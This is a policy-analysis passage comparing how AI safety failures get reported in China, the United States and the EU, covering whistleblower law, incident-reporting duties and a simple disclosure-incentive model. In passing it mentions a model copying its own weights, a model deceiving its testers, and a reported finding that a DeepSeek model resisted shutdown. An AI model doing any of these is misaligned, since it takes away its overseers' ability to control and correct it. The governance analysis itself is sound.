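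The law's protection for employees may matter more. It bars developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The largest developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. The law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper instead.

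The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Like China's measure on network incidents, the act defines an incident by the harm it does, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's deception of its testers does not count if it harms nobody.

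A voluntary EU code of practice gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to another computer. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act on their report or if the public is in imminent danger.

### Outlets for a report that fails

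The wish to conceal problems seems fairly similar in the two countries. They differ more in what someone can do when an internal report leads to no action, and this affects how companies behave even if nobody leaks anything.

Suppose a Chinese and an American company would each lose 2 units by reporting a fault and 10 if caught hiding it. Each then reports the fault if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. In the United States, the press, a lawsuit, an outside tester or a hostile politician might expose the fault, each with a 10 percent chance. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, so the American company reports it. If China has only the outside tester, the chance is 10 percent, so the Chinese company keeps quiet even though its managers are no more dishonest than the American ones.

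The real outlets are less independent than this assumes. If all four could learn of the fault only from the same engineer, the chance of discovery may be little higher than 10 percent. The Chinese state can also compensate for missing outlets by punishing concealment more harshly. If it tripled the loss from discovered concealment and left the loss from reporting unchanged, a 10 percent chance of discovery would be enough to make the company report.

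The Chinese press exposes some failures. China Media Project cites reports by two Chinese news outlets on a self-driving test car that ran over two pedestrians in Hunan in late 2025. But an accident in the street has witnesses, while a journalist reporting what a model did in a laboratory would need a source willing to risk a job and perhaps prosecution, and an editor willing to print the story. In 2003, Jiang Yanyong could not get Chinese television to air his account of SARS and relied on an American magazine to publish it.

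Even independent courts are slow to expose what companies know. American cigarette companies had evidence of the dangers of smoking by the 1960s, but most of their internal papers became public only in the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits. Chinese courts answer to the Party and give plaintiffs much less access to company files than American courts do, so they are unlikely to reveal what an AI developer knew.

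Outside testers have more freedom to report problems in China, especially when a product is public. In early 2023, Chinese security researchers exposed code in the shopping app Pinduoduo that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, and Google suspended the app. Concordia AI was also able to publish its finding that a DeepSeek model resisted shutdown, and neither group needed an employee to disclose information.

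Political competition is harder to replace. In the United States, a party out of power has a reason to find out what regulators missed and can publicize it. Rivalry between Chinese agencies and provinces can also expose bad news, since each may gain when another looks incompetent. But the rivals have the same superiors, who can settle the matter privately.

American aviation shows that good reporting need not depend on newspapers and elections. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's records, most through one central system and the rest through at least ten others. They warn that people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them as a result. China could build similar channels for AI engineers without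 loosening its control of the press.

Such channels would still depend on the regulator to act. If California does not act on an engineer's report, the engineer can take it to a federal agency or, at greater risk, to a journalist. An engineer in Hangzhou who has already tried a manager and the CAC's hotline would struggle to find anyone in China who is independent of the Party and able to act on the report.
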